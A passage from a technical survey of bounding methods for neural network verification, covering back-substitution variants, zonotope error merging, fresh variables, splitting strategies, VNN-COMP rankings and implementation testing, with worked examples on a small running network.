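The savings were much larger on residual networks. DeepPoly took about 41 hours to analyse one image on an 18-layer ResNet trained with DiffAI, using a 24-core processor. BBPoly with input summaries took 984 seconds per image on average and proved 29 of 46 images robust. With block summaries and a limit of four steps, it proved the same number but took 3,212 seconds. On the first image, input summaries reduced peak memory from 20.6 GB to 11.4 GB.

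GPUPoly's results weaken the case for these approximations when a GPU is available. It ran DeepPoly's full back-substitution on a DiffAI-trained ResNet18 of the same size in a median time of 17 milliseconds. At the same perturbation, it verified 72% of images, compared with 63% for BBPoly. The two tests used different numbers of images, so chance may explain part of the difference in verified images, but it doesn't explain the difference in time.

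### One backward pass for the output

If back-substitution takes no steps for the hidden layers, the verifier applies each weight matrix to the previous layer's numeric bounds, which is interval arithmetic. CROWN-IBP uses interval arithmetic for the hidden layers and runs full back-substitution only for the output layer.

The output pass still merges all the paths from each neuron before it chooses a line. On the running network, the only hidden bound that changes is z3's upper bound, which rises from 3 to 4. Neuron c is stable either way, so CROWN-IBP gives [−1, 3] for y, the same as full back-substitution.

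This result depends on the biases. If z3 were a + b − 3, back-substitution would give it an upper bound of x1 − 1, which is at most 0, so c would be stable and always zero. Interval arithmetic would give z3 the range [−3, 1] and leave c unstable, so the final pass would have to relax a neuron that never becomes active.

In deeper networks, wide hidden intervals also loosen the relaxations. The final pass can cancel errors from different paths, but it cannot tighten the relaxations. Interval bounds tend to loosen exponentially with depth, which explains why CROWN-IBP proved nothing on the normally trained networks in GPUPoly's comparison.

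A verifier can vary the limit by layer, running full passes for the early layers, where they take few steps, and shorter ones later. This seems a sensible way to use a fixed amount of computation because the early bounds affect every later relaxation, but none of the experiments above tested it.

### Dropping neurons once they are stable

The methods described so far for reducing computation can all loosen the bounds. Dynamic back-substitution, introduced by Kouvaros and colleagues, avoids this by stopping back-substitution early only for neurons that a partial pass has proved stable.

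The method works as follows:

1. Run forward symbolic intervals through the network and keep the two bounding functions of every neuron.
2. Start a back-substitution pass for each hidden layer, with rows only for the neurons that are still unstable.
3. At an intermediate layer, make a temporary copy of the expressions and replace that layer's neurons with their forward bounding functions. This closes the copy, which now refers only to the inputs.
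4. Concretise the copy. If the resulting bounds prove a neuron stable, drop its row.
5. Continue the original pass with the remaining rows, and repeat the test at earlier layers when it seems worthwhile.

The temporary bounds are usually tighter than those from a purely forward pass, because the partial pass has already merged paths in the later layers. A complete pass would usually give still tighter bounds, but the temporary bounds only need to be tight enough to determine the neuron's sign.

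Suppose the running network had a third hidden layer containing the neuron ReLU(y + 1.5). The forward lower bound on y is −2, so this neuron would appear unstable, with a lower bound of −0.5. After crossing the second hidden layer, the pass has the expression

y + 1.5 ≥ a/2 + 3b/2 + 0.5

The forward lower functions of a and b are both 0, so y + 1.5 is at least 0.5 and the neuron is always active. The pass can drop the neuron's row without crossing the first hidden layer. In a deeper network, the same test could save many steps.

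GPUPoly also drops rows that turn out to be stable during a pass. Dynamic back-substitution differs in using forward bounding functions to test for stability and a rule to decide when to run the test.

### When the stability test pays

Closing the expressions takes another matrix product, so testing at every layer can take more time than it saves. The rule of Kouvaros and colleagues first concretises the expressions with the current layer's numeric bounds, which takes very little time, and counts the neurons this would prove stable. It then compares the estimated work of taking that many rows back to the inputs with that of closing all the current rows.

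For r rows over a layer of n neurons, closing takes about r·n·n0 multiply-adds, where n0 is the number of inputs. If each layer has 1,000 neurons, a row might still have to be multiplied by four hidden weight matrices and the input matrix. With 1,000 inputs, dropping that row saves about 5 million multiply-adds and testing it takes 1 million, so the test must remove at least a fifth of the rows to avoid adding work. With a single input, such as a change in brightness, it must remove only about one row in 4,000.

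All the experiments used inputs with few dimensions. TinyYOLO and the two residual networks faced changes in brightness, while a convolutional CIFAR-10 network faced bias fields, which are smooth variations in brightness across an image. Compared with standard back-substitution, the running time changed as follows:

| Perturbation size | TinyYOLO | Bias-field network | ResNet18 | ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
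| 6 × 10⁻² | – | +10% | – | – |
| 10⁻² | – | +18% | −2% | −1% |
| 10⁻³ | −4% | −16% | −16% | −5% |
| 10⁻⁴ | −51% | −4% | −38% | −24% |
| 10⁻⁵ | −2% | 0% | −39% | −35% |
| 10⁻⁶ | −1% | – | – | – |

On TinyYOLO and the bias-field network, the saving is largest at an intermediate perturbation size. Few neurons are stable under a large perturbation, so the tests can drop little. When the perturbation is very small, the forward pass has probably already identified most of the stable neurons. The residual networks are deeper and have looser forward bounds, so a partial pass still identifies many more stable neurons at the smallest sizes tested.

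Dynamic back-substitution saves the least time where the bounds are too loose to prove anything. On ResNet34, neither version proved any of the 50 properties at 10⁻² or 10⁻³, and the time fell by at most 5%. Both versions proved all 50 at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, and dynamic back-substitution was 24% faster at 10⁻⁴ and 35% faster at 10⁻⁵. It therefore speeds up successful proofs but does not make difficult properties provable in a single run.

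Kouvaros and colleagues also ran the test at every step, without the rule. This removed the whole benefit on ResNet34 and reduced the largest saving on ResNet18 to 9%. On the bias-field network at 10⁻², however, using the rule increased the time by 18%, while testing at every step increased it by 10%.

The faster bounds also helped in Venus, a verifier that splits problems when the bounds are inconclusive. On ResNet18, times fell by 5% at 10⁻³, 19% at 10⁻⁴ and 25% at 10⁻⁵, but rose by 1% at 10⁻². These percentages are calculated from the paper's reported times, which do not match its printed percentages, such as 7% at 10⁻⁴.

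### Merging error terms in a forward pass

In a zonotope pass, every unstable neuron adds a column that all later layers must process. Deleting a column might make the set exclude values that the network can reach, so a pass that removes one must account for its contribution elsewhere.

One option is to replace a shared error term with separate terms for each neuron. If error term j has coefficient g_i in neuron i, the pass removes term j and gives each neuron i a private error term of size |g_i|. If the pass removes several terms at once, each neuron needs only one private term, whose size is the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients on the removed terms. The bounds on the individual neurons stay the same, but the neurons no longer share these errors.

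The loss appears when a later neuron combines them. For a weighted sum with weights w_i, the removed error term contributed |Σ w_i g_i| to the half-width before merging. After merging, the contribution is Σ |w_i g_i|, which is larger if some of the terms have opposite signs. Merging therefore loses any cancellation between different paths, but it loses nothing if all the terms have the same sign.

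In the running network, the error terms ε3 and ε4 come from relaxing a and b. Both occur in z3 and z4:

z3 = 1 + ε1 + ε3/2 + ε4/2

z4 = ε2 + ε3/2 − ε4/2

Replacing them with one private term for each of z3 and z4 leaves the bounds on these neurons at [−1, 3] and [−2, 2], but widens the bounds on y from [−2.25, 3.5] to [−2.75, 4]. All of this loss comes from ε3, because its effects through c and d previously cancelled in part, while those of ε4 already added up.

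Merging the input terms can loosen the bounds more. After the first layer, a and b both depend on x1 and x2. If each had only its own separate error term instead, x2 could no longer cancel in z3, and the bounds on z3 would widen from [−1, 3] to [−2, 4].

Merging in ESIP works the same way, except that the positive and negative entries of each row go into separate upper and lower errors. If ESIP merges every error at every layer but keeps the linear equation in the inputs, it becomes a form of forward symbolic intervals with parallel lines. This method takes time linear in depth and again gives [−2.75, 4] on the running network. A verifier can move gradually from a full ESIP pass to this faster method by choosing which columns to merge.

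Once the private terms pass through a weight matrix, several neurons in the next layer share them, so they count as columns too. Replacing m columns in a layer of n neurons saves space only if it creates fewer than m private terms, and it can create up to n. Small or old columns are natural candidates for replacement, but a small coefficient can grow in later layers, so size alone doesn't determine how much precision is eventually lost.

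### Order reduction

Private error terms don't preserve relations between neurons. Order reduction can preserve some of these relations by replacing many error terms with fewer that the neurons still share. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (Müller, Fischer and colleagues, 2023) uses this technique in the containing-hybrid zonotope, or CH-Zonotope.

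A CH-Zonotope has a centre, a matrix of shared error terms and one private error per neuron. At a ReLU, the relaxation error goes into the private part, so the matrix gains no columns. At the next weight matrix, the private errors become shared columns. Every so often, the method reduces the number of columns to p, the number of neurons in the layer:

1. Choose p directions that together span the whole space, and make them the columns of an invertible matrix B.
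2. Write every column of the old generator matrix G as a combination of these directions, by computing B⁻¹G.
3. For each direction i, add up the absolute values in row i of B⁻¹G. Call this sum r_i.
4. Multiply column i of B by r_i to get the new generator matrix.

The new set contains the old one because no choice of the old error terms can move a point further than r_i along direction i. If B is the identity matrix, each new term affects only one neuron and the result is a box. CH-Zonotopes instead use directions from a principal component analysis of the old columns, which was the tightest practical choice in high dimensions in earlier experiments.

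(An implementation should follow the steps above instead of the printed theorem, which multiplies the rows of B by r_i where the paper's explanation multiplies the columns. Scaling the rows can leave out points of the original set.)

In the running network, z3 and z4 have four error terms, which order reduction can replace with two. The choice of directions affects the final bounds:

| Error terms for z3 and z4 | Bounds on y |
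|---|---|
| All four | [−2.25, 3.5] |
| Two shared terms, with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) | [−2.5, 3.75] |
| Two private terms | [−2.75, 4] |

The shared terms recover half of the loss, but only if the verifier saves the numeric bounds on z3 and z4 before merging. The merged set gives them ranges of [−2, 4] and [−3, 3], which would loosen the relaxations of c and d. Principal component analysis provides no basis for choosing between the two pairs of directions here, because the four columns have the same total spread in every direction.

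Reducing k columns to p takes time proportional to p²(p + k). In a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, reducing 2,000 columns to 1,000 takes about 3 billion multiply-adds, ignoring constant factors. Passing 2,000 columns through one layer takes fewer, so reducing after every layer would be wasteful. With 40 layers and 200 unstable neurons in each, reducing whenever the count reaches 2,000 columns would lower the total from 195 billion multiply-adds to about 76 billion. The real saving would be smaller, because finding the directions takes time and looser bounds make more neurons unstable.

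Müller and colleagues designed the method for networks that apply the same layer repeatedly until the result stops changing. The number of repetitions isn't fixed in advance, so an ordinary zonotope could keep growing. A CH-Zonotope has a constant size, which makes the time linear in the number of repetitions instead of quadratic. It also allows a fast test of whether one set contains another. The number of columns is already limited in a feedforward network of moderate depth, so order reduction is harder to justify there.

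### Fresh variables

Representing a hidden neuron with a fresh variable restores some of the dependencies that forward symbolic intervals lose. The verifier stores the neuron's lower and upper bounding functions, then uses the new variable in place of both for the rest of the forward pass. Later occurrences of the neuron can then cancel, as occurrences of an input do.

To concretise a later bound, the verifier first replaces each fresh variable with one of its stored functions, chosen by the sign of the variable's coefficient. The expression then contains only inputs, and the verifier sets these to their worst-case values as usual. This is like a single substitution step that goes straight from the chosen neurons to the inputs.

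On the running network, making both a and b fresh gives

z3 = a + b and z4 = a − b

The bounds on z3 and z4 are again [0, 3] and [−2, 2]. Neuron c equals a + b, and d lies between 0 and (a − b)/2 + 1. The bounds on the output are therefore

y ≥ a + b − (a − b)/2 − 1 = a/2 + 3b/2 − 1 ≥ −1

y ≤ a + b ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3

A single forward pass now gives [−1, 3], the same as back-substitution, because a has one coefficient in each bound on y.

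Paulsen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *NeuroDiff*, introduced the technique for comparing two networks with the same structure but slightly different weights, such as a network and its compressed version. A fresh variable in NeuroDiff stands for the difference between corresponding neurons in the two networks. In a small example with two hidden layers, the second network uses the first network's weights rounded to whole numbers. The successive methods give these bounds on the difference between the outputs:

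| Method | Bounds on the difference |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately and subtract | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| Track differences layer by layer (ReluDiff) | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Add linear relaxations of the differences | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Add one fresh variable | [−1.65, 1.18] |

Most of the gain comes from tracking differences directly, but the fresh variable narrows the remaining interval by another 17%. Kern and colleagues later used fresh variables in DPNeurifyFV, a tool for verifying a single network.

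### Why too many fresh variables hurt

A fresh variable replaces every earlier variable in its neuron's bounding functions. If many neurons in a layer get fresh variables, the inputs and older fresh variables disappear from most expressions, so their terms can no longer cancel. Their dependencies remain only in the stored functions, which contain only the inputs as variables.

The running network shows this with just three unstable neurons:

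| Fresh variables | Bounds on y |
|---|---|
| None | [−2, 3] |
| a | [−1, 3] |
| b | [−2, 3] |
| a and b | [−1, 3] |
| a, b and d | [−2, 3] |

Making *a* alone fresh gives the full improvement, because *a* is the neuron whose two paths have opposite signs. Making *b* fresh does not change the bounds. Making *d* fresh as well removes the improvement, because *y* becomes *a* + *b* − *d* and *a* no longer appears in the expression for *d*. The verifier then substitutes the stored upper function of *d*, which already contains the upper line of *a*, and the double use returns.

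Fresh variables also make the pass slower. With n0 inputs and v fresh variables, each bounding function has up to n0 + v coefficients and a constant. Adding 20 fresh variables can multiply the work in later layers by about five for a network with five inputs, but would add very little for a network that takes images with thousands of inputs.

NeuroDiff limits the total number of fresh variables to the sum, over all layers, of the number of unstable neurons in layer l divided by l. With 50 unstable neurons in each of six layers, the limit is about 122 variables. NeuroDiff assigns these variables to the earliest unstable neurons first, so it can cover all the unstable neurons in whole layers.

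Kern and colleagues found that NeuroDiff's rule for fresh variables works poorly when most of a layer is unstable. They used it to bound one output of an aircraft collision-avoidance network in a single forward pass, while gradually raising the number of fresh variables. The upper bound improved at first and then became significantly worse. They prevented this sudden increase in error by limiting the fresh variables in each layer to a small enough fraction λ of its neurons, excluding those that are always zero.

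Within each layer, DPNeurifyFV prioritizes the unstable neurons with the widest numeric ranges, since using both ends of a wide range loosens the bounds more. It also excludes the last hidden layer, because a fresh variable introduced there cannot cancel before the output. Range is only a rough guide, because it ignores the paths that follow the neuron. For example, neurons a and b both have the range [0, 2], but only a is worth making fresh.

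DPNeurifyFV also relaxes the lower and upper functions of a neuron separately, as Neurify does, so one fresh variable can give a tighter bound than two. If only a is fresh and the first layer uses slope 0, the upper function of z4 is a. Since a is never negative, it passes through the ReLU unchanged and gives d ≤ a. Because c ≥ a, the lower bound on y is 0, which is exact. If b is also fresh, the upper function of z4 becomes a − b, which needs a relaxation, and the lower bound falls back to −1.

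This is tighter than full back-substitution, which gives −1, the best bound possible when each neuron is relaxed from its numeric range. However, the result depends on the slope chosen at ties, and DPNeurifyFV's rule would choose slope 1. In a deep network, the stored functions can also be much looser than those from a full backward pass, so fresh variables generally preserve dependencies less effectively.

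### The ACAS Xu test

Kern and colleagues tested DPNeurifyFV on four properties of each of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, for a total of 180 problems. The tool used at most 20 fresh variables and set λ to 1/2. If the bounds were inconclusive, it split the input box and tried again. Each problem ran on a single processor thread with a limit of 60 seconds.

The next table compares it with two other verifiers and with versions of itself that leave out one feature. A decided problem is one where the tool either proved the property or found a counterexample, and the times are totals over the decided problems:

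| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Undecided | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 131 | 44 | 5 | 1,048 s |
| ZoPE | 132 | 44 | 4 | 206 s |
| DPNeurifyFV | 133 | 45 | 2 | 52.7 s |
| Without fresh variables | 124 | 45 | 11 | 1,391 s |
| With NeuroDiff's selection rule | 133 | 45 | 2 | 76.4 s |
| Without its splitting rule | 132 | 45 | 3 | 346 s |

With fresh variables, DPNeurifyFV decided 178 of the 180 problems in 52.7 seconds. Without them, it decided 169 and took 26 times as long, even though that time excludes the nine additional problems it failed to decide. Tighter bounds on each box mean that fewer boxes need splitting, which saves more time than the longer expressions add. The method for selecting the variables mattered less. With NeuroDiff's rule, the tool decided the same number of problems but took 45% more time.

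DPNeurifyFV was about four times as fast as ZoPE, which uses zonotopes, but when DPNeurifyFV ran without its own splitting rule, it was slower than ZoPE. The results therefore show that fresh variables greatly improve this verifier, but not that they are better than a zonotope with the same splits. The test also limited nnenum to one processor thread, although it can use several.

Splitting the input box works well with five inputs but becomes impractical when thousands of pixels can vary independently. The networks are also small, with six hidden layers. Kern and colleagues did not run the same search with full back-substitution, so the test does not show how much precision is lost by using fresh variables, or whether 20 would be enough in a deeper network.

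## Using the bounds in a verifier and checking them

A complete verifier, which keeps splitting a problem until it has an answer, may have to bound hundreds of thousands of subproblems. The best bounding method for that search may not be the one that gives the narrowest bounds before any splitting.

### Splitting inputs and splitting neurons

An input split cuts one input's range in half. Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 2.1 in the running network. Back-substitution with slope 0 at the first-layer lower lines gives an upper bound of 3 on the whole box. The left half of the box is easy, since y is at most 4/3 there. On the right half, the bound falls with each further cut:

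| Range of x1 | Upper bound on y |
|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 3 |
| [0, 1] | 2.67 |
| [0.5, 1] | 2.4 |
| [0.75, 1] | 2.22 |

It takes five halvings to get below 2.1, and no number of halvings brings the bound down to the true maximum of 2.

Splitting an unstable neuron creates two cases, one where its input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The neuron is exactly linear in both, which is why splitting a and b was enough to prove y ≤ 2. If a ReLU network has N unstable neurons, the search ends after at most 2^N cases, because the bounds are exact once every neuron is linear. Sigmoid and tanh neurons never become linear, so splitting them gives no such guarantee.

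Neuron splits suit images, where thousands of pixels can vary and halving the range of one changes little. Their drawback is that the condition x1 − x2 ≥ 0 cuts the input box along a slanted line, so the remaining region is no longer a box. A verifier that still uses the whole box gets valid bounds but loses part of the benefit of splitting. VeriNet passes the condition to a linear-programming (LP) solver, and α,β-CROWN builds it into back-substitution.

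### When loose bounds finish first

If every branch of the search ends at depth D, the verifier bounds about 2^(D+1) subproblems. A method that takes k times as long per subproblem therefore has to make the search about log₂ k levels shallower to break even. In the earlier example with ten hidden layers, full back-substitution took five times as much computation as forward symbolic intervals and about 400 times as much as interval arithmetic. To break even, it would have to save about 2.3 levels of splitting compared with symbolic intervals and 8.6 compared with interval arithmetic.

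Two entrants in the 2026 verifier competition come close to testing the extremes. Agate uses interval arithmetic and splits the inputs. SuperSimple runs CROWN and then α-CROWN, and never splits. The results that Ladner and colleagues report include these numbers of proved properties:

| Benchmark | Inputs | Most proved by any tool | Agate | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 139 | 85 | 54 |
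| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 30 | 418 | 162 | 161 |
| Aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN) | 4 | 59 | 0 | 14 |
| Malware classifiers | about 4,000 | 121 | 0 | 120 |

On small networks with five inputs, the loosest bounds with input splitting proved more than optimised bounds without splitting. Splitting the inputs did not help when there were thousands of them. Intervals also proved nothing on the taxiing network, which has only four inputs but about 203,000 parameters. These counts are only a rough guide, because Agate is an early implementation and the two tools ran on different hardware. The best tools on all four benchmarks combined fairly tight bounds with splitting.

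### What has to be recomputed after a split

Splitting the input changes the box that every bound starts from, so every method has to run again from the first layer. The parent box's bounds remain valid for each half, so the verifier can keep the tighter of the old and new bounds at each neuron.

After the verifier splits a neuron in layer k, the bounds up to layer k still hold. A forward pass (symbolic intervals, zonotope or ESIP) can restart at layer k if the verifier has stored that layer's expressions. Back-substitution can skip the passes for layers 1 to k, but the passes for later layers still have to go back to the inputs, because their coefficients change when they cross layer k.

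For the network with ten hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, 200 of them unstable in each, the share of the original computation that remains is:

| Layer of the split neuron | Zonotope or ESIP | Back-substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 67% | 78% |
| 9 | 16% | 20% |

These figures leave out the output layer, which needs little computation. Late splits therefore take much less time than early ones under both methods.

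Memory use can outweigh this small advantage of the forward methods. Storing the zonotope at every layer takes about 84 MB per subproblem in single precision, so a queue of 1,000 subproblems would need about 84 GB. Back-substitution needs to store only the numeric bounds, about 80 KB per subproblem, because the slopes can be computed from them. A verifier can save more time by keeping all the parent's hidden bounds and rerunning only the output pass. This is valid, but the later relaxations do not improve.

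### Ranking neurons by their errors

The output rows of ESIP's error matrix give a ready-made estimate of what splitting each neuron would gain. VeriNet's impact score for neuron h is

s(h) = |T| · |min(E_th, 0)| + Σ max(E_ih, 0), summed over i in T

where t is the correct class and T is the set of wrong classes that the bounds have not yet ruled out. The first term has the weight |T| because raising the lower bound on the correct score helps against every wrong class at once. VeriNet splits the neuron with the highest score.

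The formula uses the rows for the two classes separately, so it does not account for any cancellation between them. In the running network, with c and d as the two scores, neuron a would get 0.75 from c's row but only 0.25 from the row for y.

The score covers only what Henriksen and Lomuscio, in *DEEPSPLIT*, published in 2021, call the direct effect of a split. Removing a neuron's error also tightens the bounds on later neurons and therefore their relaxations. To estimate this indirect effect, DeepSplit works backward from the last hidden layer and computes

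s(h) = direct score + Σ r_kh s(k), summed over later hidden neurons k

Here r_kh is E_kh/u_k if E_kh is positive and E_kh/l_k if it is negative. This ratio estimates how far the split moves k towards being stable. A similar formula scores the inputs, so the verifier can choose between splitting an input and splitting a neuron. DeepSplit allows input splits only down to a set depth and then splits only neurons, so the search is guaranteed to end.

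The LP step changed as well. VeriNet's split condition sets each earlier error to its worst value separately from the output bound. DeepSplit gives each error a variable between 0 and 1, which the split condition and the output bound share. Worked by hand for the upper bound on y, which starts at 3.5, the scores and results are as follows. Each bound is the larger one from the two cases, and both versions keep the parent's bounds:

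| Neuron split | VeriNet score | DeepSplit score | Bound, separate errors | Bound, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| b | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| c | 0.75 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 3.5 | 3 |

b ranks highest on both scores, but splitting it lowers the bound in only one of the two cases, to 0.67, and leaves the larger bound unchanged. The worst input is x1 = 1, x2 = −1, where b's lower line plus its error is already 2, the true value. Making b linear removes the error but raises the slope from 1/2 to 1, and the two changes cancel. Henriksen and Lomuscio call this change of slope the propagation effect and leave it out of the score, since they found little sign that it matters in ReLU networks. Splitting d gives the best result, but only with shared errors.

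### What the experiments attribute to bounds, splits and search

VeriNet's main experiments compare it with the later, ESIP-based version of Neurify. Both tools use the same bounding method, so VeriNet's lead must have another cause. Henriksen and Lomuscio used three fully connected digit classifiers with 48, 100 and 1,024 ReLUs, perturbations of 1 to 15 (apparently on a pixel scale of 0 to 255) and a one-hour time limit. Of the 1,350 problems, 810 were safe, 453 had counterexamples and 81 were solved by neither tool. The other six were excluded because Neurify did not stop at the time limit.

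VeriNet found every counterexample in less than a second, while Neurify timed out on several. Counting each timeout as an hour, VeriNet was 4,068 times as fast as Neurify in total. It needed to split on only one of these problems, so nearly all of this gain came from its counterexample search, which starts from the LP solver's solution and follows the gradient of the score difference. On safe problems that needed splitting, VeriNet was usually about ten times as fast. Neurify splits layer by layer from the front, so the scoring rule probably explains much of this difference, although the code differed too.

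The next network had two convolutional layers, two fully connected layers and 4,804 ReLUs, with 50 images for each perturbation size:

| Perturbation | VeriNet: proved | VeriNet: counterexamples | Neurify: proved | Neurify: counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 49 | 1 | 49 | 1 |
| 5 | 42 | 2 | 37 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 15 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 12 |

Splitting accounts for the extra proofs at a perturbation of 5, where Neurify started splitting in the fully connected layers and skipped the convolutional ones. At larger perturbations, the whole gain comes from finding more counterexamples. On a CIFAR-10 network with 56,384 ReLUs, VeriNet proved 37 of 50 images robust at a perturbation of 0.2 and none at 0.5.

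DeepSplit changed the bounds too. It runs back-substitution, then ESIP, and uses the tighter hidden bounds, while ESIP's errors still supply the scores. Tests on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons removed one change at a time:

| Version | Problems solved | Time | Branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DeepSplit | 75 | 31.6 s | 8,643 |
| Direct score only | 75 | 429.9 s | 174,040 |
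| ESIP without back-substitution | 72 | 5,568.3 s | 1,470,569 |
| Separate errors in the LP | 75 | 184.7 s | 82,966 |

Tighter bounds reduced the number of branches the most, by a factor of 170, compared with 20 for indirect scores and about 10 for shared errors. Tighter bounds hardly changed the time per branch, because a back-substitution pass through two layers is short. The pass would take a larger share of the time in a deeper network, which the tests don't cover.

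The wider comparison used seven networks from the 2020 competition and a limit of 30 minutes. On three fully connected digit classifiers, with perturbations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, DeepSplit proved 109 properties and found 68 counterexamples. The best other tools managed 107 and 66. On four convolutional networks, the perturbations were 0.1 and 0.3 for digits and 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10:

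| Verifier | Proved | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSplit | 240 | 42 |
| VeriNet | 188 | 42 |
| ERAN, complete mode | 251 | 3 |

DeepSplit and VeriNet use much the same gradient search and, unsurprisingly, found the same number of counterexamples. DeepSplit's 52 extra proofs must come from its other changes. ERAN proved more than either but was among the slowest tools. The paper also reports that DeepSplit was 90 times faster than VeriNet on the fully connected networks and 12.3 times faster on the convolutional ones, but those figures compare each tool's fastest cases, which may not be the same problems.

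### Cutting the input region along a neuron's boundary

An input split can follow a neuron's boundary instead of an input axis. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, give a small example. For x and y in [0, 1], the network computes

ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x)

which is the larger of x and y and never exceeds 1. Symbolic intervals give an upper bound of 1.5. Halving x or y can bring this closer to 1 but never reaches it, because some box always contains part of the line y = x, where the second neuron changes state. One cut along that line makes the neuron linear on both sides and proves the bound.

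The DCut tool rotates the coordinates so that the cut runs along an axis, and an LP solver finds a new box around each part. DCut bounds the network in both the new and old coordinates and keeps the tighter result for each neuron. In a deep network, the lower and upper functions of the neuron being split differ, so DCut makes up to three parts: one where the lower function is at least 0, one where the upper function is at most 0, and one in between where the neuron may remain unstable.

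Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, which halves input ranges, on the ACAS Xu networks. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.53% of cases but less time in only 11.58%. In one case, DCut ended with 64 proved subproblems and ReluVal with 33,000. ReluVal could finish most problems quickly by brute force, and on these DCut's LP calls took more time than they saved.

DCut also replaces ReluVal's relaxation with Neurify's tighter one, so the reduction in subproblems doesn't measure the effect of the cuts alone. Testing a version with Neurify's relaxation and ordinary input halving would have separated the two effects.

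### Bounding methods in the 2025 and 2026 competitions

The table combines the rankings in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) with the 2026 results. The counts are for the 2026 regular track. A star set is like a zonotope whose error terms must also satisfy linear inequalities.

| 2026 | 2025 | Tool | Main bounding method | Proved | Counterexamples |
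|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | α,β-CROWN | Back-substitution with optimised slopes, plus cutting planes | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | – | Vibecheck | Zonotopes, star sets and optimised slopes | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | 3 | PyRAT | Zonotopes | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | 2 | NeuralSAT | Abstraction inside a logical search | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | 5 | NNV | Star sets, with zonotopes as a filter | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | 4 | CORA | Zonotopes in batches on a GPU | 878 | 898 |
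| 7 | – | Bright | Bound propagation on a GPU | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| 8 | – | n2v | Star sets, zonotopes and boxes | 632 | 1,045 |
| 9 | – | SuperSimple | CROWN and α-CROWN, no splitting | 544 | 1,007 |
| 10 | – | ACT | Abstract execution with splitting | 799 | 759 |
| 11 | 6 | nnenum | Star sets, zonotopes and DeepPoly-like bounds | 683 | 695 |
| 12 | 7 | SobolBox | Sampling, no guaranteed bounds | 204 | 355 |
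| 13 | – | Agate | Intervals with input splitting | 254 | – |

No entrant's description mentions ESIP. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, scored 2,278.6 points, compared with 2,344.0 for α,β-CROWN.

The ranking doesn't show that back-substitution beats zonotopes. The clearest reason is SobolBox, which searches for the extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation and reports a property as true if it finds no violation. This doesn't prove the property, yet SobolBox earned full marks on LinearizeNN and on another benchmark with two inputs.

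Wrong answers also change tools' rankings a lot. NeuralSAT solved 89% of the sentence-classifier problems but scored zero on that benchmark because of 86 wrong answers or missing counterexamples. Without its penalties there and on one other benchmark, it would have scored about 1,866 points and finished ahead of PyRAT, which scored 1,813.6.

The results also depend on the scoring rules and the choice of problems. Every benchmark has equal weight, whether it contains 12 problems or 1,080, and no tool gets credit for speed within the time limit. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks after removing images that plain CROWN could already verify. SuperSimple proved nothing on either, but because of that filtering, this is little evidence of how CROWN does on ordinary images. Tools also differ in hardware, tuning and the benchmarks they support. A better way to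 choose a bounding method is to switch methods inside one verifier and keep everything else the same, as DeepSplit's tests did.

### Testing an implementation

The first check is to evaluate the network at many inputs and confirm that every neuron's value lies within its bounds. ACT does this to detect errors. The samples should include corners of the input box and points found by gradient search, because random points rarely reach the extremes.

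With a symbolic method, one should check the bounding functions at each sample as well as the final numerical bounds. For example, the misprinted formula in the VeriNet paper gives an upper function whose maximum on the running network is 0.25. Only about 41% of random inputs produce an output above that maximum, but the output exceeds the upper function itself at every input, so one sample is enough to expose the error.

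Some tests have exact answers:

- If the input box is a single point, the bounds must equal the network's output.
- With parallel lines and the same hidden bounds, ESIP, a zonotope and back-substitution must agree up to rounding.
- On a network with a handful of ReLUs, one can solve an LP for every combination of active and inactive neurons and get the true range.

A tighter result is not necessarily a better one when two implementations disagree, since the tighter one may be wrong.

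Recording the average interval width and the share of unstable neurons in each layer, next to the range seen in samples, helps show where precision is lost. For ESIP on the running network, the widths of z1 and z2 are exact, z3's interval is twice as wide as its true range, and y's is almost three times as wide. ESIP also counts c as unstable, although no sample of z3 is negative. If many neurons in a layer are counted as unstable but show only one sign in the samples, it makes sense to spend extra time tightening that layer's bounds. If the samples show both signs, the neurons really are unstable, and only splitting or a joint relaxation will help.

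### Floating-point rounding

The proofs behind all these methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Single precision keeps 24 binary digits, so 16,777,216 + 1 is rounded to 16,777,216. Errors are usually far smaller than that. Adding 1,000 numbers of size about 1 gives an error of about 0.06 at worst, and usually much less. But a branch-and-bound search stops work on each subproblem as soon as its bound passes zero, so some final bounds may pass zero by so little that rounding could change their sign.

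DeepZ, DeepPoly and GPUPoly round their bounds outward to keep them valid, and PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU. In 2020, Henriksen and Lomuscio compared VeriNet, Neurify and Marabou (a verifier based on logical constraint solving), none of which accounted for rounding at the time. They knew of no published case where this had caused a wrong robustness result. If a tool doesn't account for rounding, one can at least repeat the closest cases in double precision and treat bounds very near zero as undecided.

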